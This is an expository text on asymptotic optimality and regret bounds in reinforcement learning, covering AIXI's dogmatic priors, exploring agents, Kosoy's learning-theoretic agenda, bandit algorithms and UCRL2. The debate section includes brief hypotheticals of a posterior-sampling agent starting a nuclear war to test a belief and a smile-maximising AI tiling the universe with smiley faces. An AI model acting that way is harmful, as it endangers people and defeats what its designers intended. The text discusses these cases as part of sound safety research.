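No deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if a program can compute the discount function. With γ = 0.9 the argument is short. Suppose "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. Every "down" opens a gap of at least 0.05, so a strongly optimal policy can play it only finitely often. Build a second environment that starts paying 1 for "down" after the policy has played it for the last time, and the policy never finds out. (If the agent's horizon lengthens with age, a single "down" costs next to nothing, so the general proof uses long runs of them.)

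No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. Given such a policy, a programmer can write an environment that runs a copy of it and gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the policy takes. The policy then receives 0 at every step when it could receive 1.

The third limit concerns very far-sighted agents. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), then at step t half of all the remaining weight lies at step 2t or later. After a million steps, the agent gives the next million steps as much total weight as everything after them. To check whether a long run of "down" unlocks a large reward, it would have to explore for about as long as it has already run. Doing this infinitely often takes up a fixed share of its steps, so its average gap doesn't vanish, but if it stops, it misses the reward in some environment.

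Leike's thesis stresses that the results about strong optimality and far-sighted discounting apply only to deterministic policies. The proofs construct an environment that changes just after the policy explores for the last time, and a stochastic policy has no fixed time at which this happens.

For ordinary geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter also constructed a weakly optimal agent. It keeps a list of all the environments in the class and acts optimally for the first one that fits the data so far. At step n it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/n, and the burst lasts about log n steps. The bursts total roughly 100 steps in the first million, and exploration takes up a vanishing share of the agent's time. But the bursts never stop and keep getting longer, so if the agent's model is wrong in a way that matters, some burst will eventually include the actions that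 reveal the error.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose γ = 0.99, the agent has two actions to choose from at each step, and a reward of 1 per step lies at the end of one particular sequence of 40 actions. The sequence is worth finding because its value at the start is about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a safe alternative. A burst of coin flips finds it with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, and the expected number of bursts in the first N steps is only about ln N. If the agent has to find the reward by luck, it may therefore need something like e^(10¹²) steps. The theorem still holds for this agent, so a guarantee without a rate can mean little in practice.

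### Dogmatic priors

Orseau's theorem allows that AIXI might do well in most environments and miss only some late surprises. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI can do far worse with a bad prior. The paper's main example, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI keep following almost any policy.

For the commuter from earlier and the policy "always walk", we can define a new environment called Hell. As long as the commuter walks, Hell produces the same observations and rewards as ξ, AIXI's ordinary prior-weighted mixture of all the environments in its class. The first time the commuter does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. Hell belongs to AIXI's class because "always walk" is computable and a program can approximate ξ from below. We can then mix Hell and ξ with weights in the ratio 1 to ε. If ε = 0.01, Hell gets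 about 99% of the weight and ξ about 1%.

While the commuter walks, Hell and ξ assign the same probability to everything that happens, so Bayes' rule never shifts weight between them. Even after years of walking, the commuter is still 99% sure that waiting for a bus leads to Hell. Waiting therefore has an expected value of at most 0.0099, even if it earns the maximum reward under ξ. Walking has the same value under Hell as under ξ, so as long as that value stays above 0.01, the Bayes-optimal commuter keeps walking and never tries waiting for a bus.

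The new prior still gives positive weight to every environment in the class, including the true one, and each keeps about 1% of its old weight. In pure prediction, a change like this would do little harm. When Ray Solomonoff's prior, the basis for AIXI's, is used to predict a computable sequence of digits, switching to another universal Turing machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. No such theorem is possible for AIXI, because an agent's false beliefs can stop it from taking the actions that would correct them, whereas a predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed.

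A dogmatic prior can make AIXI fail even at very simple tasks. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third digit right. Leike and Hutter point out that it will score 1/3, which is worse than guessing at random. In a bandit, it can get stuck on any arm with a positive expected reward. An agent that maximizes only the next reward avoids the problem in the prediction task, because the prospect of zero reward forever afterwards doesn't affect its choice.

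Even if nobody would choose a dogmatic prior, it is hard to say which priors are acceptable without already knowing how the agent should behave. A designer could require that the Turing machine behind the prior be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then the choice of standard machine matters. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by averaging over machines according to how easily they simulate one another, and found that the average he needed doesn't exist. It seems fair to treat dogmatic priors as a proof that Bayes-optimality guarantees very little by itself, though they don't show that an agent with a sensibly chosen prior would behave this badly.

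The same construction shows that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends heavily on the choice of prior. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when we measure it with a different prior. Conversely, for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a prior under which it scores close to the maximum. If the agent has a finite lifetime, each deterministic computable policy is the only Bayes-optimal policy for some prior of this kind.

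### Pareto optimality

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy, whatever prior AIXI uses.

To see why, suppose policy B beats policy A in this sense. The two must differ, so after some history A takes an action that B doesn't. We can build an environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes A's action, and 0 forever otherwise. A does better than B there, so B doesn't beat A. The environment is computable even if A isn't, because it needs to store only one finite history and one action. A policy that ignores its rewards therefore passes this test, as AIXI does.

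### Agents that keep exploring

The repairs all make the agent explore more than is Bayes-optimal under its prior. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore described in 2013, adds exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent. At each decision, the agent calculates the most it could expect to learn about the environment by exploring. If that amount is above a threshold, which falls slowly towards zero, it explores for a full effective horizon, the number of steps that contain nearly all of its remaining discounted reward. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step.

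In the two-armed bandit with p = 0.05, one pull of the unknown arm yields about 0.29 bits of information on average, so BayesExp pulls it once the threshold is below that. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for every prior that gives all the environments positive weight, provided the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. To achieve this, it sometimes explores even when its beliefs imply that doing so will probably lose a lot of reward or be dangerous.

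Peter Sunehag and Hutter developed another approach, optimism, starting in 2012. An optimistic agent acts as if the most favourable environment it hasn't ruled out were the true one. In the bandit, it pulls the unknown arm straight away, and either gets the predicted reward or rules out the hypothesis that predicted it.

Posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling, does not need a measure of information or a rule about optimism. The version in Leike's thesis repeatedly draws an environment from the posterior and follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon instead of a single step. The thesis proves that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments, with no condition on how the discount function behaves.

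The simplest case is when the environments are deterministic. If the agent draws an environment that overestimates the rewards, it receives less than predicted and rules that environment out. An environment that underestimates the rewards is harder to rule out, because following its optimal policy may never produce evidence against it. But the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent keeps drawing it or others whose optimal policies work about as well. Following those policies earns higher rewards than the pessimistic environments predict, which rules the pessimistic environments out.

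This version isn't strongly optimal, because it commits to each draw. Leike's thesis gives an example where finding a possible reward takes two exploratory actions in a row. If the reward isn't there, turning back after the first action would be better, but the agent takes the second anyway. With γ = 0.9, the agent falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.045 infinitely often.

### From asymptotic optimality to regret

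An asymptotically optimal agent can still have linear regret, since it may already have fallen into a trap. Leike's thesis rules this out by requiring the environment to be recoverable. An agent that behaves as badly as possible for t − 1 steps and then switches to the optimal policy may have a lower expected future value than one that followed the optimal policy all along. In a recoverable environment, this difference goes to zero as t grows. If the environment is recoverable and the discount function is positive, decreasing and has an effective horizon that grows more slowly than t, then any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean, such as posterior sampling, has sublinear regret.

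Geometric discounting meets the conditions on the discount function, but its horizon never lengthens, so an environment is recoverable only if recovery gets faster and faster. In his thesis, Leike suggests weighting the reward at step t by e^(−√t)/√t instead. At step 10,000, about 99% of the remaining weight falls within the next 940 steps, and at step 1,000,000, within the next 9,200. The horizon grows, giving the agent more time to recover, but shrinks as a share of the agent's age. With this discounting, any finite-state POMDP is recoverable if the agent can always get from any state to any other that matters in the long run.

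Sublinear regret doesn't imply asymptotic optimality in mean. An agent that pulls the bad arm at every time step that is a power of 2 has a regret of only 20 after a million steps, but it never stops making these mistakes, and each one loses a full unit of reward.

Extra exploration can also be much worse on average than Bayes-optimal behaviour. Suppose a bandit has one arm that pays 0.99 and 100 others, of which one pays 1 and the rest pay 0, with each of the 100 equally likely to be the best. In an example of this form, Leike's thesis compares a Bayes-optimal agent that always takes the 0.99 with a posterior sampler that tries the other arms until it finds the best one. If the sampler draws again after every pull, it wastes about 50 steps. The Bayes-optimal agent loses only 1 in the first 100 steps and takes about 5,000 steps to lose as much as the sampler. Whether searching is better depends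 on how much the designer cares about rewards that far away.

All of these agents keep explicit models of possible environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, the first agent without such models to be proven asymptotically optimal in general environments. If its hypotheses contain a grain of truth, AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning its gap eventually stays within a chosen tolerance ε. This is weaker than the gap converging to zero, and a fixed tolerance allows an agent to keep exploring at a small constant rate.

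## Why do agent-foundations researchers want guarantees for every environment?

Agent foundations is the largely mathematical study of what it takes for a system to pursue goals well in a world it doesn't fully understand. Its researchers hope to use the answers to make very capable AI safe. Within this field, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda seeks a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, built on the theory of learning algorithms.

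In *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Soares and Fallenstein argued for agent-foundations research on the grounds that designing an AI aligned with human interests has theoretical prerequisites beyond those for designing a misaligned one. Vanessa Kosoy compares the theory she wants to cryptography in her 2023 status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. A proof that a protocol is secure doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password, but it reduces the question of whether the protocol is safe to whether its assumptions hold. Kosoy hopes for similar proofs about AI designs.

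The agenda starts from AIXI, and Kosoy counts the lack of frequentist guarantees among AIXI's main problems. AIXI is optimal on average under its prior, but it can get permanently stuck in particular environments. Kosoy gives three reasons for wanting more than average optimality.

### Learning a fact means acting on it

One argument, from Kosoy, starts with the definition that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. An agent that can learn which hypothesis in a class is true must therefore come to act optimally whichever one is true, which is a frequentist guarantee. Kosoy concludes that we could use a theory of such guarantees to work out which facts agents can learn, and the rates in its theorems to work out how much data they need.

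She wants the rates because some alignment proposals rely on an AI learning human values. Suppose an AI gets one piece of feedback a minute about what a person wants, and its regret after T pieces is at most 10√T. Its average loss falls to 0.01 after a million pieces, which is just under two years of feedback around the clock. If the bound is 1,000√T, getting down to 0.01 takes ten billion pieces, or about 19,000 years. (An upper bound doesn't show that learning has to be this slow, so ruling out a proposal would also take a lower bound.)

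This argument depends heavily on defining learning by behaviour. A Bayesian could instead say that an agent has learned a fact when it believes it, and in that sense AIXI does learn to predict the results of the policy it follows. But for an AI that is supposed to serve someone, behaviour seems the right test. If it serves 999 users perfectly but never learns what the thousandth wants, its average loss is at most 0.001 per step, which is an excellent Bayesian result but doesn't help the thousandth user.

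### One universe

A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over a large ensemble of possible universes. But we observe only one universe, and an agent with a good average can still do terribly in any universe that has little weight in that average. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concludes that Bayes-optimality doesn't explain why an agent would do well in our universe, or why the algorithms that do well here should be Bayes-optimal.

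A Bayesian can reply that the prior already represents our uncertainty about which universe we are in. This is a good reply for a designer who has to choose an agent in advance, since expected reward is natural to maximise when you don't know where the agent will end up. The reply doesn't help someone who has watched an agent succeed and wants to know why.

Still, a Bayesian can bound the regret in our universe by dividing the Bayesian regret by our universe's prior weight. This bound is useful only if our universe has a short description.

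Kosoy adds that our universe isn't in the ensemble, because a realistic agent can only consider hypotheses that are feasible to compute with. This is also a problem for the usual frequentist theorems, since a guarantee for every environment in a class doesn't cover a universe outside it.

### From foraging to rockets

Evolution selected humans for how well they did in an ancestral environment, where they had to gather berries and run away from lions, yet they turned out to be reasonably good at writing code and designing rockets. This would be surprising if human intelligence only fit that environment, so Kosoy takes it as a hint that some frequentist guarantee underlies intelligence.

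"Hint" is about the right word for this evidence. It comes from one species, and programming and foraging take place under the same physical laws. People also designed programming languages for human minds, so it's less impressive that people can cope with them.

Kosoy also wants guarantees for several agents learning at once, since a future AI will have to deal with humans and other AIs. Such a theorem might show that the agents' behaviour converges to a particular solution concept from game theory, or that each agent eventually gets at least a certain amount of reward.

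### Could evolution have found a good prior?

In 2018, Kosoy and a critic had an online exchange about a version of the two doors in which one button leads to Heaven and the other to Hell. No learnable class contains both arrangements of the buttons, and Kosoy asked what assumption could rule one of them out. The critic thought that we shouldn't rule out either, and that it would be better to give up on asymptotic optimality and build something more like AIXI, with a fixed prior and no guarantees for a broad class of environments.

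On this view, evolution tries many priors, and there are many simple ones. If one of them makes an agent do well in our world, evolution can produce an animal that uses it. The animal may be good at new tasks because they take place in the world its prior fits. Nobody has to show that the animal would do well in other worlds.

The critic also didn't expect learning theory to directly produce an algorithm we would trust with big decisions. Suppose an agent that uses posterior sampling assigns a 5% probability to nuclear war being good, say because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. Each time the agent samples a hypothesis to act on, there is a 5% chance that it starts a war. If its beliefs didn't change, the chance of war within ten samples would be about 40%. Humans have to avoid nuclear war by thinking about it, because trial and error would be far too destructive.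 The critic thought learning theory could still help by giving us better intuitions about which prior to use, since specifying the right one directly seems hard.

Kosoy agreed that an agent shouldn't start wars to test theories. She wanted to characterise the environments in which an agent can learn enough about a danger before reaching it. But she thought that if an agent's success in our world is a coincidence, the theory hasn't captured the whole concept of intelligence. The exchange led to a sharper version of her point, which is that evolution's search explains how animals got a good prior, but not why there is a simple prior that does well in our universe. An agent with unlimited computing power could start out knowing physics if physics is simple enough. There is no similar argument for an agent with limited computing power, which can't work out everything that simple laws imply.

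This demand seems fair, but a frequentist theorem would meet only part of it. The theorem would show that a certain kind of agent does well in every environment with some property, and we would still have to explain why our universe has that property. But the theorem would help us predict where else the agent will succeed, much more than knowing only that a particular prior works in our universe.

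The critic suggested some candidates for the property: physical laws are the same everywhere, they act locally, and the predictable effects of most actions die away after a while, often as heat. Kosoy found these reasonable. She interpreted several of them as meaning that the world is effectively reversible for an agent that doesn't disturb it too much. The two positions therefore explain human success in fairly similar ways. They differ more on what to build, because the critic expected that no asymptotically optimal agent would be both useful in our world and reasonably likely to avoid disaster.

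Kosoy also had a computational argument: she suspected, without proof, that agents can efficiently approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour only when the class is learnable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states that once environments can contain irreversible transitions, the approximation is NP-hard even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses, so there is almost certainly no efficient method that works in general. This is a problem for a fixed-prior agent, but not a decisive one, because NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases and the critic needs only one good prior for which the calculation is manageable.

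### Paranoia and optimism

A prior can be simple and still be bad. Kosoy's example is an agent that thinks raising its left arm will plausibly send it to Hell. This hypothesis is simple, so a simplicity-weighted prior gives it significant probability. The agent never raises its arm, so it never learns otherwise. She called this "Bayesian paranoia", and the dogmatic priors from the previous section are an extreme form of it.

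Kosoy suspected that some optimism is part of what we mean by rationality, and she thought optimism had a good track record. The first scientists to experiment with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. As far as she knew, no physics experiment caused serious worry until the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, unless you count Edward Teller's suggestion during the Manhattan Project that an atomic bomb might set off fusion in the atmosphere. By then, physicists knew enough to identify specific dangers.

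The track record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to count an experiment that had destroyed the world. Early experimenters also had some evidence of safety that didn't depend on optimism, since lightning had been producing much larger electrical discharges than theirs for billions of years.

Kosoy tentatively suggested a way to build optimism into a prior. Start with an unbiased prior ζ₀ and reduce the weight of each environment according to the agent's regret there:

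ζ(μ) is proportional to ζ₀(μ) · exp(−β · Regret(π, μ)).

The number β sets how optimistic the prior is. The policy π is roughly the Bayes-optimal policy for the new prior ζ, with some random mistakes added. Since ζ and π depend on each other, we have to look for a consistent pair.

Suppose the agent gets 0.5 per step for keeping its arm down. In a safe world it gets 1 per step for raising its arm, and in a dangerous world it gets 0 forever after raising its arm once. Without the random mistakes, the formula allows the agent to be paranoid and never raise its arm. This policy has regret in the safe world and none in the dangerous one, so the formula moves weight to the dangerous world, which gives the agent even more reason to keep its arm down.

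If the agent makes random mistakes and lives long enough, it will raise its arm by accident fairly early. In the safe world this teaches it something useful, so its regret per step is small, but in the dangerous world it loses nearly everything. The formula therefore moves weight to the safe world, and the agent starts raising its arm on purpose.

The critic thought this was a hack because it assumes that the world is generally favorable to the agent, whereas our knowledge of physics supports only more specific kinds of optimism. The criticism seems right to me as a matter of design, since the formula reduces the weight of worlds where mistakes would do the most harm, whether or not there is evidence against those worlds.

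### Environments nobody believes in

Bayesians also object more generally that a worst-case standard gives weight to environments that nobody believes in. In the two-door example, an agent that follows this standard flips a coin even if the chance that door B pays is one in a trillion.

Jacob Steinhardt's essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* gives one version of the frequentist answer. A typical frequentist method assumes that at least one model in a class is good, and guarantees an error not much larger than that model's. A Bayesian method assumes that the data came from the prior, and guarantees to do at least as well as any other method. The Bayesian guarantee is stronger, but Steinhardt points out that its assumption very rarely holds, and that a prior's assumptions can be hard to identify.

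His main example is someone who bets on horses after watching a billion other people place their bets. Some algorithms guarantee that the bettor will do almost as well as the best of the billion, even if an adversary picks the winners. If a bettor loses between 0 and 1 on each race, the standard bound on regret against N people over T races is √(T · ln N / 2). For 1,000 races, this is about 102 with a billion people and about 59 with a thousand. Even if nearly all of the billion bet badly, including them raises the bound relatively little because it depends on the logarithm of their number.

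This works because the bettor finds out how everyone did in every race. At the doors, the agent sees only one outcome and can't go back, so protecting against the unlikely environment means giving up almost half of the total reward. The Bayesian objection is therefore strong for irreversible choices and weak for repeated bets.

A frequentist guarantee also doesn't have to treat every environment equally. Steinhardt describes a frequentist version of Solomonoff's method that predicts about as well as any Turing machine, given an amount of data that depends on the machine. If error is measured as the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, this method is just Bayesian updating, and the prior weights determine how long the guarantee takes to become useful for each machine.

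Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied that Bayesianism is the background theory of knowledge that should explain why any algorithm works, including the frequentist ones, rather than a toolbox of algorithms. *Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian* disputes that methods are good only to the extent that they approximate an ideal Bayesian. One participant in the dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* prefers to judge the two schools by the work they produce, and counts bandit algorithms as a great frequentist achievement.

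Yudkowsky also asked how a frequentist guarantee would handle an AI that maximises smiles. For a long time it produces smiles by making people happy, but once it is powerful enough, it fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. Steinhardt sketched an algorithm that can always consult its programmers for a small fixed penalty, but he thought the example too vague to be a good test. More broadly, he answered that if we make no assumptions, moving a speck of dust might cause the universe to explode. For every program that fits the past, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until the agent's next decision and then gives the agent an enormous loss. A Bayesian gives such programs a low prior probability, which Steinhardt considers a way of ignoring the problem.

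Both approaches need assumptions here, but the frequentist one makes the difficulty visible. Suppose two hypotheses predict the same evidence until a decision where the wrong choice is fatal, and the best choice differs between them. Then no class that contains both is learnable, and regret theorems do not apply. A Bayesian calculation produces an action whether or not the class is learnable.

### Wanting both

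Kosoy doesn't think we have to choose between the two standards. She defends expected utility maximisation, and she has claimed that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing average Bayesian regret for some natural prior. She expects this to hold even for deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to choose actions, although we don't yet know how to describe the right prior or how quickly the regret vanishes.

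For countable classes and long horizons, the frequentist and Bayesian standards differ only when the class isn't learnable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* attributes part of this to how theorists usually define frequentist guarantees. Kosoy thinks that traps and password-guessing games call for a better definition, whereas a true environment outside the hypothesis class may call for a different kind of agent. She gives posterior sampling in environments without traps as a simple example of a computationally feasible algorithm that approaches Bayes-optimality. Those are also the environments where the standard regret bounds apply.

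## How fast can an agent learn when every mistake can be undone?

In an environment without traps, the reward an agent can lose from one mistake is limited. In a bandit it loses reward only on the current step, and in an MDP with diameter D it loses about D steps' reward. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) states the assumption behind most regret bounds for MDPs that never reset: the best long-run average reward must be the same from every state. Otherwise a mistake could put the agent in a state with a lower average, and it would fall further behind at every step. Under this assumption theorists can prove frequentist guarantees with explicit rates, and for bandits and finite MDPs they know the best possible rates up to logarithmic factors.

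### Optimism in bandits

An agent that always pulls the arm with the best average so far can fail badly. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The agent tries each arm once. One time in ten, the better arm returns 0 on that first pull and the agent never goes back to it, losing an average of 0.4 per step from then on. Its expected regret over T steps is therefore at least about 0.04T.

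Exploring at random on a small share of steps fixes this, but slowly, because when the agent explores, it keeps testing all the arms equally often, including those it already has good reason to reject. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) shows that with the best choice of that share, regret over T steps is of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) for K arms, up to logarithmic factors.

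Upper-confidence-bound algorithms (UCB) explore only the arms that could still be the best. After trying each arm once, the agent repeats three steps:

1. For each arm, compute the average reward from its n pulls so far.
2. Add and subtract √(2 log(2KT²/δ)/n) to get a confidence interval.
3. Pull the arm whose interval has the highest upper end.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its arm's true average at every step.

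Suppose for simplicity that each interval extends 1/√n either side of the arm's average after n pulls. Arm A has averaged 0.60 over 400 pulls, so its interval runs from 0.55 to 0.65. Arm B has averaged 0.50 over 25 pulls, so its interval runs from 0.30 to 0.70. The agent pulls B because B could be as good as 0.70. If B is that good, the agent has found a better arm. If it isn't, more pulls will narrow B's interval until its upper end drops below A's.

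The proof follows the same reasoning. The chosen arm's upper end is at least as high as the best arm's upper end, which is at least as high as the best arm's true average. The chosen arm's own true average lies somewhere in its interval, so a pull can't lose more than the width of that interval.

Without the logarithm, an arm's nth pull adds at most a constant times 1/√n to the regret, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n. The sum of these bounds over the K arms is largest when the agent divides its T pulls evenly, which gives K · 2√(T/K) = 2√(KT), times the constant. With the logarithm, Foster and Rakhlin's bound is of order √(KT log(KT/δ)).

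No algorithm can guarantee worst-case regret below order √(KT). Suppose every arm averages 0.5 except one, which averages 0.5 + Δ. Detecting a difference of Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² pulls per arm, or K/Δ² in total. If Δ is about √(K/T), finding the better arm takes about all T steps, so the agent loses Δ on most of them, for a total of about √(KT).

### Why regret can grow like log T and like √T

In one fixed bandit, regret eventually grows much more slowly than √T. If an arm's average reward is Δ below the best, UCB pulls it only while its confidence interval is at least Δ wide, so at most about 8 log(2KT²/δ)/Δ² times. With two arms, a gap of 0.2 and δ = 5%, the limit is about 4,560 pulls in a run of 10,000 steps and 6,400 in a run of a million, a 40% increase for a run 100 times as long. Each of these pulls adds Δ to the regret, so each inferior arm adds regret of order (log T)/Δ.

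Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that this logarithmic growth is unavoidable. Their theorem covers any policy whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T in every bandit of a given type, which excludes a policy that simply always pulls the first arm. For large T, the regret of such a policy is at least about

log T · Σ Δₐ / KLₐ, with the sum over the inferior arms a.

KLₐ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average evidence that one pull of arm a gives against the hypothesis that it has the same reward distribution as the best arm. If two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise, the divergence is about 0.0204. The agent must pull the worse arm about 49 · log T times, or roughly 680 times in a million steps.

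The logarithm comes from how sure an agent must be before it dismisses an arm. An agent that wrongly dismisses the best arm loses an amount proportional to T, so the probability of this mistake must be around 1/T to keep the expected loss small. Getting the probability that low takes about log T units of evidence.

Both rates are correct because the √(KT) bound lets the gap vary with the horizon, while the logarithmic bound holds the gap fixed. With two arms and constants left out, a good algorithm's regret is about the smaller of ΔT, the cost of always pulling the wrong arm, and (log T)/Δ:

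| Gap Δ | Regret, T = 10,000 | Regret, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46 | 69 |
| 0.03 | 300 | 460 |
| 0.004 | 40 | 3,450 |

Regret in each row eventually grows like log T. But the gap that causes the most regret shrinks as T grows, and regret at that gap grows roughly like √T. A designer who knows that the arms differ by at least 0.2 should use the logarithmic bound. Without such knowledge, only the √(KT) bound covers every case.

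### Thompson sampling's two guarantees

Thompson sampling acts on a random draw from the agent's beliefs instead of using confidence intervals, so the agent picks each arm with exactly the probability it assigns to that arm being best. For any prior, Foster and Rakhlin give a Bayesian regret bound of √(KT log K) for K arms and T steps, or about 480 when K = 10 and T = 10,000.

The proof tracks how much the agent learns about which arm is best. Because of the way the agent picks arms, its expected loss in a round is at most √(K · E), where E is the average squared error of its prediction for the arm it pulls. If E is large, the reward is likely to be far from the prediction and teach the agent a lot. But at the start the agent is missing at most log K units of information about which arm is best, so it can't have large expected losses for long.

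Shipra Agrawal and Navin Goyal proved a frequentist bound for the same algorithm. If each arm pays 0 or 1 and the agent starts with a uniform prior over each arm's probability of paying, its regret is at most of order √(KT log T) in every bandit. For a fixed bandit, they also proved Lai and Robbins's logarithmic rate with almost the same constant.

The Bayesian and frequentist rates differ only by a logarithmic factor, but the Bayesian bound holds for every prior, whereas the frequentist bound needs a suitable one. The uniform prior is suitable because it never leads the agent to rule out an arm. After ten pulls that all paid 0, the agent still has a 1 in 2,048 chance of sampling a value above 0.5 for that arm, so it occasionally tries the arm again. If the prior put all its probability on the best arm paying little, the agent might never pull that arm, and its regret would then grow linearly.

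### UCRL2

In an MDP the agent has to learn where its actions lead as well as what they pay. UCRL2, the algorithm that Auer and colleagues introduced in the paper that defined the diameter, applies optimism to both. It needs to know the S states and A actions, but not the diameter. It works as follows:

1. For each state and action, compute the average reward and how often each next state followed.
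2. Form the set of all MDPs that fit these figures. After n tries of an action in a state, the reward may differ from its average by up to √(7 log(2SAt/δ)/(2n)) at time t. The next-state probabilities may differ from the observed frequencies by a total of up to √(14S log(2At/δ)/n).
3. Find the MDP in this set where an agent could earn the highest average reward, and a nearly optimal policy for it.
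4. Follow that policy until the agent has tried some action in some state as often since step 1 as in its whole life before. Then return to step 1.

The search in step 3 covers infinitely many MDPs but is easy to carry out. The algorithm estimates how valuable each state is by working backwards from future rewards. For each action, it moves as much probability as the set allows from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. Each round of this calculation takes about S²A operations.

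Auer and colleagues call one pass through the four steps an episode, although the environment doesn't reset. The doubling rule in step 4 keeps episodes rare. With 20 states and 10 actions, the agent changes its policy at most about 3,060 times in a million steps. Rare changes help because the agent may need up to D steps after each one to reach the states where the new policy earns high reward.

The regret bound extends the argument for bandits. The optimistic MDP promises at least as much reward as the agent could really get, so regret is at most the difference between the promise and what the agent receives. In the optimistic MDP, no state can be worth more than D above another, because an agent in the worse state could travel to the better one in D steps and miss at most 1 per step. If the next-state probabilities are wrong by about √(S/n), the promise is therefore too high by at most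 about D√(S/n). Adding this up over SA pairs of states and actions, just as for SA arms, gives D√S · √(SAT) = DS√(AT). The full theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's regret satisfies

Regret ≤ 34 · DS√(AT log(T/δ)) for every T > 1.

The constants in the bound are large enough to matter. Regret over T steps is at most about T anyway, so the bound is informative only once it falls below T. With 20 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 30 and a failure probability of 5%, that takes about 1.2 × 10¹¹ steps, or about 3,800 years at one step per second.

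Auer and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, and any S, A, D and T that meet some mild conditions, there is an MDP where expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT). The example meets these conditions, and at 1.2 × 10¹¹ steps the lower bound is about 400,000. The upper bound is 300,000 times as high. The difference between DS and √(DS) accounts for a factor of only about 24, the logarithm for another factor of 5, and the constants 34 and 0.015 for about 2,300. The theorem is therefore of very little use for predicting how UCRL2 would do in a small MDP like this one, and is mainly useful for showing how difficulty grows with size.

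An example with a set of waiting states that give no reward shows why D appears in the lower bound. Each action there has a chance of about 1/D of taking the agent to a state where it receives a reward of 1 per step for about D steps, and one action has a slightly better chance than the others. The agent is effectively playing a bandit with about SA arms, each of which gives a reward of about D with probability about 1/D. The reward per pull has a variance of about D, compared with at most 1/4 for an ordinary arm with rewards between 0 and 1. Higher variance makes the arms harder to compare, and regret grows with the square root of the variance, which gives √D · √(SAT).

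### Better bounds for MDPs that never reset

The diameter can overstate how much reward an agent loses by taking a detour. If every state gives almost the same reward, an agent loses little by being in the wrong one, even when the way back is long. Later work therefore uses the span of the optimal bias, which is the largest difference in total long-run reward between any two starting states under optimal play. The span is never larger than D and can be far smaller. If the span is c, the corresponding lower bound is of order √(cSAT).

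Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, presented the first algorithm to match this rate, up to logarithmic factors, in practical computing time. The only earlier method with the same rate required a bound on the span in advance and had to solve optimisation problems with no known efficient solution. Their algorithm, PMEVI-DT, needs neither. Like UCRL2, it plans in an optimistic MDP, but it also estimates from the data how much better one state can be than another and uses those estimates to restrict its plans.

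PMEVI-DT's total running time is of order DS³AT if it uses UCRL2's confidence sets. In the example, this comes to about 2.4 million basic operations per step, up to a constant factor, which an ordinary computer can handle.

The guarantee is less practical. It adds a second term to the optimal one, of order c · S^(5/2) · A^(3/2) · T^(9/20), with additional logarithmic factors. This term grows more slowly than √T, so it eventually becomes negligible. But with 20 states, 10 actions and a span of 30, and with constants and logarithms left out, it remains the larger term until about 10⁸⁷ steps. Under the same assumptions, UCRL2's older bound is lower than the new one until about 10⁵⁹ steps. These figures compare only the proven bounds, and the newer algorithm may still perform better than UCRL2. Boone and Zhang proved that an efficient algorithm can achieve the optimal rate.

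### Posterior sampling in episodes

Many theorems about MDPs assume that the environment resets every H steps, so no mistake can affect later episodes. If the rules are the same at every stage of an episode, the lowest achievable worst-case regret over T total steps is of order √(HSAT), up to logarithmic factors. If the rules can differ between stages, there is more to learn and the rate is H√(SAT). In 2017, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Ian Osband and Rémi Munos achieved the √(HSAT) rate for long enough runs with UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm that adds an uncertainty bonus to its value estimates.

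Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, or PSRL, applies Thompson sampling to these MDPs, drawing one MDP from the posterior each episode. Osband, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved a Bayesian regret bound of order HS√(AT) in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013), the first guarantee they knew of for an algorithm not based on optimism.

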